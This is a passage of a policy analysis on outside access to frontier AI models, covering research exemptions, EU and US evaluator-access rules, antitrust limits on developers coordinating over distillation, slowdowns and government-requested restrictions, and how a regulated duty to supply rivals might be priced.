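Copyright law is another worry. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused, on the advice of the Copyright Office.

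The Office refused the exemption mainly because the researchers were held back by fear of losing their accounts, not by section 1201. It was right that a developer's power over testers comes from its control of accounts, since an exemption from copyright law couldn't stop a company from closing one. The refusal probably did little damage, because typing an unusual prompt may not count as bypassing a technical lock, and an older exemption for security research remains.

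### Suing researchers or shutting them out

Social media companies have tried both methods against researchers they disliked. New York University's Ad Observatory project asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said it was protecting users' privacy, as an FTC order required. An FTC official publicly replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. The reply embarrassed Facebook but gave the researchers no legal right to get their accounts back.

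X instead sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in 2023. The group had published critical reports about hate speech on X, using posts it had scraped and data from an analytics service. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising that it said the reports had cost it. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. Advertisers had left because of what the reports said, and X hadn't claimed that the reports were defamatory. Its claim under the anti-hacking statute failed because it hadn't identified the kind of technical harm the statute covers. X appealed.

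A developer that sued over a critical safety report would have the same trouble with damages. It would need to show harm from the testing itself, which is hard because the tester has already paid for the model's answers. A lawsuit would also draw attention to the report. The developer can instead close the tester's account with almost no effort or expense, and under American law the tester can do very little about it.

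### Who has to open up, and to whom

Some newer laws and agreements set out what the company must do, ranging from an order backed by a fine to a promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | What the company must open | Who may publish | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A national regulator vets researchers who apply | Data about a very large platform or search engine | The researchers, who must make their results free to read | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
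| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | After release, its most capable version, that version's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The evaluators, usually after a delay of at most 30 working days | The developer can no longer rely on the Code to show that it obeys the AI Act |
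| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants one | Nothing to outside evaluators | The developer reports on its own safety work | No penalty for turning evaluators away, but fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
| White House Accord | The developer | Undefined | Undefined; auditors report to a board committee | No legal penalty |

### The European rules

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving independent researchers a right to test. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which is often Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the company.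 The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to accept the objection.

Researchers can also request public data without going through the full procedure. The Commission enforced this in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

However, Article 40 covers data about a service, such as which posts it recommended. It doesn't entitle anyone to experiment on a model or use a version without safeguards. It also applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a platform or search engine. The biggest chatbots probably have enough users to meet the size requirement. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU.

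The AI Act gives access to the Commission, which has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether it follows the rules. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and the developer can't replace them with people it prefers.

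An evaluator can't use this power on its own initiative. It can report its concerns to the Commission but can't require it to act. A company that builds products on a model has a formal right to complain that the model's developer broke the act, but a safety researcher doesn't.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer must have independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks before its release. The developer can skip this if the model is roughly as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

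After release, the developer must publish criteria for choosing evaluators and give an "adequate" number of them free access. It also promises not to ban or sue them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. This gives researchers most of the safe harbour they had asked for, and better publication terms than Transluce got from OpenAI.

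The protection covers only evaluators that the developer has accepted under criteria it writes itself. The Code also focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The psychologist who tests chatbots for advice about eating disorders might not qualify, and the developer could still ban her for jailbreaking.

### The American states

State laws mostly require developers to describe their own safety work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, because they know the most about their models, while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

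SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that they were not involved at all. A developer that promises outside tests in its framework must keep that promise until it publishes a new version, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

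New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach. Illinois used both laws as models, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), but went further. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI companies to have an independent audit every year, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports.

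*Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the audits Illinois requires as audits of safety practices, so an auditor might check whether a company followed its own testing plan without running any tests on the model. A company that needs an audit must still admit an outside auditor, which California and New York don't require. The Illinois law creates work for auditors, but a company that dislikes one auditor can presumably hire another.

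### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

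On 3 December, the companies each agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim to" convene them by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

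Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, and its auditor might then wait a month to learn which standards to check.

Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Schellman would gain business from stricter rules on who may audit, but the criticism is fair.

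The EU's Digital Services Act already has rules of this kind for the largest online platforms, which must pay for a yearly audit. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The White House Accord has no comparable rules.

The accord may still have some legal effect. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so a company that announced an independent audit and never had one done would risk FTC action. But the accord's promise is so vague that few actions would break it.

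### The gaps that remain

In *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), Diakopoulos argues that the value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and on policies that secure all three. The Commission's power under the AI Act does well on independence and access, at least when the Commission chooses to use it. No law can do much about methods yet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. A guaranteed right to test would therefore sometimes give access to evaluators whose methods couldn't answer their questions.

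The most serious gap is probably internal use. The AI Act mainly concerns models that a developer puts on the European market, so it may not cover one that the developer uses only internally. California requires large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developers do the assessments themselves. After the Hugging Face break-in, an outsider could investigate OpenAI's internal models only because OpenAI agreed.

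Evaluators who do get access can publish their findings only if their contracts allow it. The Consumer Review Fairness Act doesn't cover negotiated agreements, and under the White House Accord auditors report their findings to the board. A developer in the United States can therefore give an evaluator access, learn of a serious flaw and keep it from the public, unless a disclosure law covers that flaw.

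People who test on ordinary accounts need only to keep the access any customer can have, not a model's weights or a desk in the developer's office. No American law stops a developer from closing their accounts because it disliked what they found.

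## What changes when developers act together or at a government's request?

A developer that turns away a rival on its own faces little risk under American antitrust law unless it has monopoly power. If it agrees with another developer to turn the rival away, both can break the law even if neither has monopoly power, and a court may find the agreement illegal without considering whether it raised prices. An informal government request won't protect them, though a binding order usually will.

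### Group boycotts

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a company. The railroads that jointly owned the St. Louis bridges lost a case over a similar arrangement in 1912, and *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) extended the principle to news. The bylaws of the Associated Press, a cooperative of about 1,200 newspapers, barred members from selling news to outsiders and let a member object when a local competitor applied to join. After an objection, the applicant had to pay a large sum and win a majority vote of the members.

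The Supreme Court upheld a ruling against these bylaws. It rejected the defence that excluded newspapers could still buy news from other agencies, because losing access to the largest agency could seriously hurt a newspaper. The Associated Press could still choose its members, as long as it did not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member.

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop alleged that the department store next door, which sold the same goods, had agreed with ten national manufacturers that they would not supply the shop, or would supply it only on worse terms. The defendants replied that customers could go to hundreds of other appliance shops nearby. The Court held that a boycott could be unlawful even if its victim was so small that its closure would make little difference to the economy.

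The Court became more careful in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The retailer could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. Courts generally condemn a boycott automatically only if the boycotters have market power or control something the victim needs to compete, and if they have no plausible argument that their agreement makes the market work better. Otherwise, a judge has to weigh the agreement's effects.

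Developers would have trouble using that exception. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of enterprise spending at the end of 2025, though none had a monopoly. If all three agreed not to supply Cursor, it would lose every leading closed model on sale to the public. None of them could any longer answer that the other two sell something just as good.

Cursor would still have to prove an agreement. If Anthropic read OpenAI's announcement and decided on its own to cut Cursor off too, the two companies would have acted alike, which is lawful. If their executives had first promised each other to do it, the companies would have a serious legal problem.

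### Sharing intelligence about distillation

Distillers can spread their accounts over several developers and resellers, so one developer may see only part of a campaign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would be an obvious place for developers to share what they have seen. But its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Schnabel and Crane quote this testimony in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, and blame antitrust law for much of the members' reluctance to discuss distillation.

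The legal risk depends on what the developers share and what they agree to do with it. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI and Google that a distiller is using a particular reseller and sends its prompts in a recognisable pattern. Each company then checks its own logs and decides for itself what to do. This is fairly safe, provided nobody also shares prices, spare capacity or release plans.

*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) supports this kind of exchange. Cement manufacturers promised builders enough cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders made the same deal with several manufacturers and ordered far more than the job needed. The manufacturers began sharing details of these contracts and lists of customers who were late in paying. The Supreme Court allowed this because companies may warn each other about fraud if each remains free to use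 the warning as it likes.

Sharing a list of banned accounts is riskier because the list names customers. It should still be lawful if OpenAI treats Anthropic's list as a reason to investigate. If every developer automatically bans every account on the list, a court could infer that they have agreed to boycott those customers. Automatic bans would also spread mistakes. A safety tester whose repetitive prompts looked like distillation to one company could lose access to all the main closed models in a day.

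An agreement to ban a named firm is the most dangerous of these arrangements, even if the firm has copied its competitors. In the 1930s, dress designers formed the Fashion Originators' Guild to fight manufacturers who sold cheap copies of their designs, which neither copyright nor patent law protected. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and held that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying had been illegal in every state.

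If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to supply SpaceX because xAI distilled OpenAI's models, their agreement would look much like the guild's boycott. Developers don't own their models' outputs either, if Henderson and Lemley are right. A court might be receptive to a national security argument if the target were a Chinese laboratory, but developers hardly need an agreement to refuse one, since each can do so on its own, as Anthropic already does.

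### The bill and its critics

Schnabel and Crane argue that company lawyers block even harmless cooperation because the rules are unclear. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, is among those asking the agencies for guidance on AI safety.

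Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so Schnabel and Crane also want a statute. They point to cybersecurity, where the agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about threats. Companies were still nervous, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption in December 2015. Schnabel and Crane aren't neutral, since their Law Reform Institute gave input to the sponsors of a similar AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

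Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, alongside a House version. It would allow companies to share information and assistance in good faith about certain risks, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release or use of AI to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department first but would not need its approval. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted almost entirely for security reasons.

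Schnabel and Crane want the second permission, which goes much further than the first, because one developer's caution may achieve little by itself. If Anthropic sells a new cyber model only to trusted customers while OpenAI sells an equally strong one to everyone, a distiller can use OpenAI's instead. But if both companies agree to hold back their models, a court could treat that as an agreement to restrict output, which is close to the centre of what antitrust law forbids.

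The bill's permission to share information excludes "boycotting", but its permission to agree on delays and restrictions has no such limit. Developers could therefore argue that the second permission lets them ban a named firm, as a limit on the "use" of AI. The ban would have to address a listed risk, so OpenAI's ordinary commercial worry about SpaceX probably wouldn't qualify. A Chinese-owned company would be an easier target. The public could not see the notice to the Justice Department, so the company might have trouble finding out that an agreement existed.

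Most of the experts who responded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers had banned competitive bidding, saying low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not let them defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Supporters of an exemption can argue that this rule is why developers need a new law, while opponents can argue that the rule is good and should be preserved.

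Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies want protection from competitors. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do a lot of joint safety work through existing channels.

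The cement case suggests that Miller is right about exchanging signs of fraud. A narrow exemption for that would barely change the law and might reassure the companies' lawyers. Agreements to restrict who can use a model are harder to defend, because the companies judging the risk would also benefit from excluding a competitor. Congress has been slow to act on either, though senators tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

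### The lawsuit over slowing down

The fear of private lawsuits proved realistic. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less than under normal competition.

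The alleged agreement happened mostly in public, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all responded favourably that day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. However, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (2026) reported that the company was also asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal.

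Competitors can form an unlawful agreement in public, so the openness of the exchange is no defence. But since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. Four executives who say that slowing down would be wise may not have agreed to do it. Amodei's request for permission to hold talks suggests that the companies had not reached an agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026), Mowshowitz read the company's stock-market filing to mean that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

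The subscribers would also have trouble showing harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and OpenAI's was cheaper than its predecessor. They might say progress would otherwise have been even faster, but that is hard to measure.

The plaintiffs don't challenge the companies' lobbying for regulation or an exemption, and such a challenge would fail. Under a doctrine named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would hurt their rivals, but they may not impose the restriction themselves while they wait. The suit was less than three months old in early December, and no ruling had been reported.

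### Could developers agree to admit evaluators?

A shared rule that every developer must admit outside evaluators would carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down, because it would not shut out a competitor or set how much anyone sells. It would also remove the disadvantage that Charnock and colleagues see for companies that admit evaluators voluntarily. A court would probably weigh the rule's effects, and its benefits would be easy to explain to customers who can't test a model's safety themselves.

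The details could still cause trouble. If no developer could release a model until an evaluator approved it, the rule would start to resemble an agreement to delay releases. If the developers also agreed on a maximum fee for evaluators, they would be fixing a price.

A joint list of approved evaluators could become a boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas burner maker complained that an industry association had refused its product a seal of approval, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for it. It alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. An auditing firm left off the developers' list could make the same complaint, and so could a small developer that lost customers because it couldn't afford the required evaluation.

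The developers could reduce these risks by publishing objective criteria, letting an independent body apply them and leaving release decisions to each company. They may not need an agreement, since Anthropic has already given METR access on its own. The White House Accord is a step towards a shared promise on outside auditors, but a president's support doesn't settle whether an agreement between competitors is lawful.

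### When the government wants a refusal

Governments have also started to influence who gets access. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The controls lasted 18 days, according to Schnabel and Crane.

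A company generally doesn't face antitrust liability for obeying a binding federal order, because it isn't agreeing with a competitor and courts don't normally punish a company for obeying another law. This protection doesn't cover the company's own choices. An American customer could point out, for example, that the order covered only foreign nationals, though Anthropic could reply that it had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality. Anthropic hardly needed an antitrust defence, because it acted alone and removed the models from its own competitors and their competitors alike.

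OpenAI, by contrast, restricted a model at the government's request. It initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that officials were choosing which companies got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

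Officials insisted that participation was voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes one as saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the administration was dictating access. A developer that later wanted to blame the government for a refusal would have to rebut the official's statement.

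The leading precedent is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). During the Depression, big oil companies arranged to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep prices up. They said federal officials had known about the plan and encouraged it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, reasoning that officials could not grant immunity informally when Congress had set out a formal way to get approval.

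A security company left off the GPT-5.6 list would have a weak case against OpenAI alone, because it would need to prove monopoly power or an attempt to gain it. Its case would be stronger if OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on which security companies to exclude. *Socony* suggests that the White House's approval wouldn't exempt that agreement from antitrust law. If officials had instead sent each developer the same list, and each had decided separately to follow it, there would be no agreement between competitors to challenge.

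Developers that want real protection from antitrust liability need a statute, and the Defense Production Act already provides one for some emergencies. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them an antitrust defence for carrying those agreements out. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. State governments can also protect companies, but only if state policy clearly calls for the restriction on competition and officials actively supervise it. European courts excuse a company if the law required its conduct or left it no room to compete, so a request from the US government would be a poor defence there.

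### The UK institute

Antitrust law offered no remedy when, in September 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly reports that the request followed the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

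Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That could justify a short delay if officials were worried about an unfixed weakness. This reason is less convincing for models already on public sale, although the institute often tests versions with fewer safeguards. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies didn't object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1.

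The administration soon backed down. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has since had substantial access to at least OpenAI's models. On 1 December it published results from its tests of simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the results don't prove that the institute had access to that model before release.

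## What would a duty to supply rivals require?

If Congress or the EU required developers to supply their rivals, the law would probably have a regulator write the terms, because the Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* that judges do this badly. The regulator would have to set a price and decide who qualifies, which models they can buy and when, who waits when chips are scarce, and whether a rival may train its own models on the outputs.

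### Who gets which model, and when

A test for who qualifies would have to be strict enough to keep out distillers using shell companies, but a strict test would also shut out start-ups. The EU set a test of this kind in July 2026, when it told Google how to share search data with competitors. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), an applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must either have offered search there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. A similar test for AI models would probably admit Cursor but not a new company with no customers.

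The simplest duty would cover only models already on general sale, because the developer has published prices and instructions for them. But a developer could then use its best model in its own coding tool without having to supply that model to rivals. The regulator could close that gap by including any model that powers the developer's own products. It would then need an exception for models that are too dangerous to sell widely, and would have to judge whether a developer's safety concerns were genuine.

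A delay can make access nearly worthless. If the law let developers wait three months before supplying rivals, Cursor would have received GPT-6 Astra just as OpenAI began selling a much cheaper model with the same score.

Scarce chips create a different problem. Suppose a developer's servers can handle 100 million requests a day. Its own products use 50 million and its customers use the rest. A rival then gains a legal right to buy 20 million, which raises total demand to 120 million. If the regulator cuts everyone equally, each gets about 83% of what it wants, so ordinary customers get worse service because of a law that helps a competitor. If the developer may serve itself first, the rival and the other customers get about 71%, and the developer can use a shortage to slow competing products.

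### The efficient-component rule

*The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors* (Baumol and Sidak, 1994) defends the efficient component-pricing rule for companies that sell rivals something the rivals need. Under this rule, a rival pays the owner's cost of supplying the input plus the profit the owner gives up by supplying it. The paper's example is two railways that compete on half of a route, while one of them owns the only track on the other half.

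The same arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose a developer's coding assistant sells for $12 per task. Running the model costs $2, and everything else, such as the interface and customer support, costs $4. The developer makes $6, which it loses if a rival uses its model to win the sale.

access price = cost of supply + profit forgone = $2 + $6 = $8

At that price the rival has $4 left for its other costs. If those costs are $3, it can charge $11.50 and make 50 cents per task. The developer still gets its $6, and the rival does its part of the job for less. A rival with other costs of $5 would lose $1 per task at the $12 price, so it stays out. If the regulator instead set the access price at $2, this second rival could make up to $5 per task even though it is less efficient than the developer.

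The rule protects the developer's $6 margin whether or not the developer deserves it. The rival with other costs of $3 must charge at least $11 to avoid losing money, but could charge as little as $5 if access were priced at $2. Protecting the margin encourages investment if the developer earned it by building a better model, but keeps prices high for customers if it comes from a lack of competition. In *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, a comment on the original article, Kahn and Taylor accept that the rule achieves technical efficiency, but not that it preserves all the other benefits competition should bring.

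Judges have also disagreed about the rule. In a dispute over access to New Zealand's telephone network, the High Court adopted it and the Court of Appeal rejected it. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted it as consistent with the country's competition law, according to Baumol and Sidak's later reply to critics.

The forgone profit is also harder to measure than the example suggests. *The Access Pricing Problem* (Armstrong, Doyle and Vickers, 1996) shows that it falls when the products differ or the rival has other ways to get the input. If only one in four of the rival's sales would otherwise have gone to the developer, the forgone profit is $1.50 per sale and the access price is $3.50. Frontier models are probably a similar case, since a coding company that can't get Claude will often use GPT and keep its customers. The regulator would have to estimate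 the fraction of the rival's sales that would have gone to the developer, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Why a price per token misses distillation

The rule assumes that the owner's loss grows with each unit it sells. When a railroad lets a competitor run a train on its track, it loses one load of freight, and the track is free again once the train has passed. But a rival that trains on a model's answers can keep taking the developer's customers long after it stops buying those answers.

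Suppose two companies each buy 32 billion tokens from a developer at $15 per million, for $480,000. One passes the answers to its users, and the other uses them to train a competing model that later costs the developer $50 million in profit. To cover that loss, the developer would have to charge the second company about $1,560 more per million tokens. Even if only one buyer in ten trained a competing model this way, spreading the loss over all ten would add about $156 per million, more than ten times the original price, and drive away honest customers.

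The price of ordinary access can't deal with customers training their own models on a model's answers. The regulator could let developers charge more only for that training, but it would have to know which customers do it. If it knew that, it could forbid the training or make the developer and the customer negotiate a separate licence.

### Leased telephone lines

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the statute behind *Trinko*, was a large American experiment with a duty to supply rivals. It required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors. These parts, called unbundled network elements, included the line to a customer's home and the switch that routes calls. A competitor could lease the line and install its own switch, or lease everything it needed and sell the service under its own name.

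*The Tragedy of the Telecommons*, by Sidak and Spulber, explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based the price on total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC) plus a reasonable share of the company's common costs. Sidak and Spulber criticize this method and wanted a version of the efficient-component rule instead. The FCC rejected that rule because it starts from retail prices, which regulators had not tied to cost.

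TELRIC bases prices on what an efficient network would cost with current technology, regardless of what the company actually paid. Suppose a piece of equipment cost $1,000 a few years ago, would cost $600 now, and lasts ten years. If we ignore interest, the competitor pays $60 a year for it, although it costs the owner $100 a year.

A regulator could try this for models, but the price would depend heavily on how it treated the cost of training. If a model cost $1 billion to train and produces 500 trillion tokens in its lifetime, training adds $2 per million tokens. If a better model replaces it after half that many, training adds $4. The regulator would have to guess the number of tokens in advance. A price based on an efficient developer's costs might also leave out failed experiments, which are a normal part of research.

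The telephone companies sued almost immediately. In *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court let the FCC choose a pricing method but threw out its list of network elements, because the FCC had not properly considered whether competitors could get them elsewhere. A list of frontier models that developers must supply would face the same objection, since several companies sell similar ones. The Court upheld the FCC's pricing method, TELRIC, in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002). But the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's revised lists in 2002 and 2004, and in 2005 the FCC ended the duty to lease switches to competitors serving ordinary households. AT&T, which depended on leased networks to sell local service, had already stopped seeking new residential customers.

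The evidence on investment is mixed. In *Verizon*, the Supreme Court noted that the new competitors had spent about $55 billion on their own facilities between 1996 and 2000. That shows leasing didn't stop them from building, but they built during a stock market boom, and many soon went bankrupt.

Studies of the effects of leasing reached different conclusions. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004) found that, in states where leasing was more expensive, competitors built more of their own lines relative to the number they leased. Hazlett and Caliskan (2008) found that broadband over telephone lines grew faster after the FCC relaxed its sharing rules. But Willig and colleagues (2002) found that the established companies invested more where lease prices were lower, perhaps because competition forced them to improve. AT&T, which wanted low lease prices, filed that study with the FCC. The effect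 of the rules is hard to separate from the effects of the boom and the crash that followed.

Cheap leasing probably does discourage companies from building for themselves when they could. For AI, that is a reason to be more careful about granting access to a laboratory that could build its own model than to a coding start-up.

### The Google search remedies

Judge Mehta's order against Google is a more recent example and deals directly with AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, requires Google to share data with "qualified competitors" and to supply them with search results and advertisements through an API (syndication). AI chatbot companies can qualify if they have a plan to compete in search. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that the court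 wanted to undo some of Google's unlawful gains and give new search engines time to become good.

The EU's search-data order is based on the Digital Markets Act, so the Commission did not have to prove that Google had broken the law. The two orders answer many of the questions that a regulator of model access would face.

| Question | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Competitors that plan to invest in search, protect data and pose no national security risk | Search services and chatbots that search, if they meet the tests for size, experience or funding, and security |
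| What must Google supply? | Data about web pages and users, search results and advertisements | Anonymised data about queries, rankings, views and clicks |
| At what price? | Marginal cost for data, and terms no worse than other customers get for results and advertisements | The extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
| For how long? | Five-year licences for results and advertisements | Up to five years for each competitor |
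| What may competitors do with the data? | Serve users of a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product | Improve their search services, but not train general-purpose AI models |
| Who checks the competitors? | A committee of five experts | Independent auditors, at least once a year |

The US judgment limits how much competitors can rely on Google. In the first year, they can get Google's results for at most 40% of their American queries, and the limit falls over five years because the court expects them to build their own search technology. This partly addresses the objection about investment. A declining limit would suit an AI laboratory that needed help getting started, but not a coding company, which would still lose its supplier, though gradually.

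Mehta also protected Google against copying. Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, and it only has to answer queries from human users in the United States, so a competitor can't generate millions of artificial queries and collect the results. The same limit on queries to a model API would stop the simplest kind of distillation, but it would be hard to apply to coding agents, which send many automated requests for each human instruction.

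Google also can't use competitors' search queries for its own products, beyond the narrowest use its existing syndication contracts allow. A coding company would want the same protection from an AI developer, since its prompts would show the developer what its customers need.

To enforce all this, the committee can interview Google's staff, inspect its systems and read its source code. Google funds the committee, but its members can't work for Google or a competitor while they serve or for a year afterwards. An AI regulator would need similar access to find out whether a developer was really short of chips or was giving rivals slower service.

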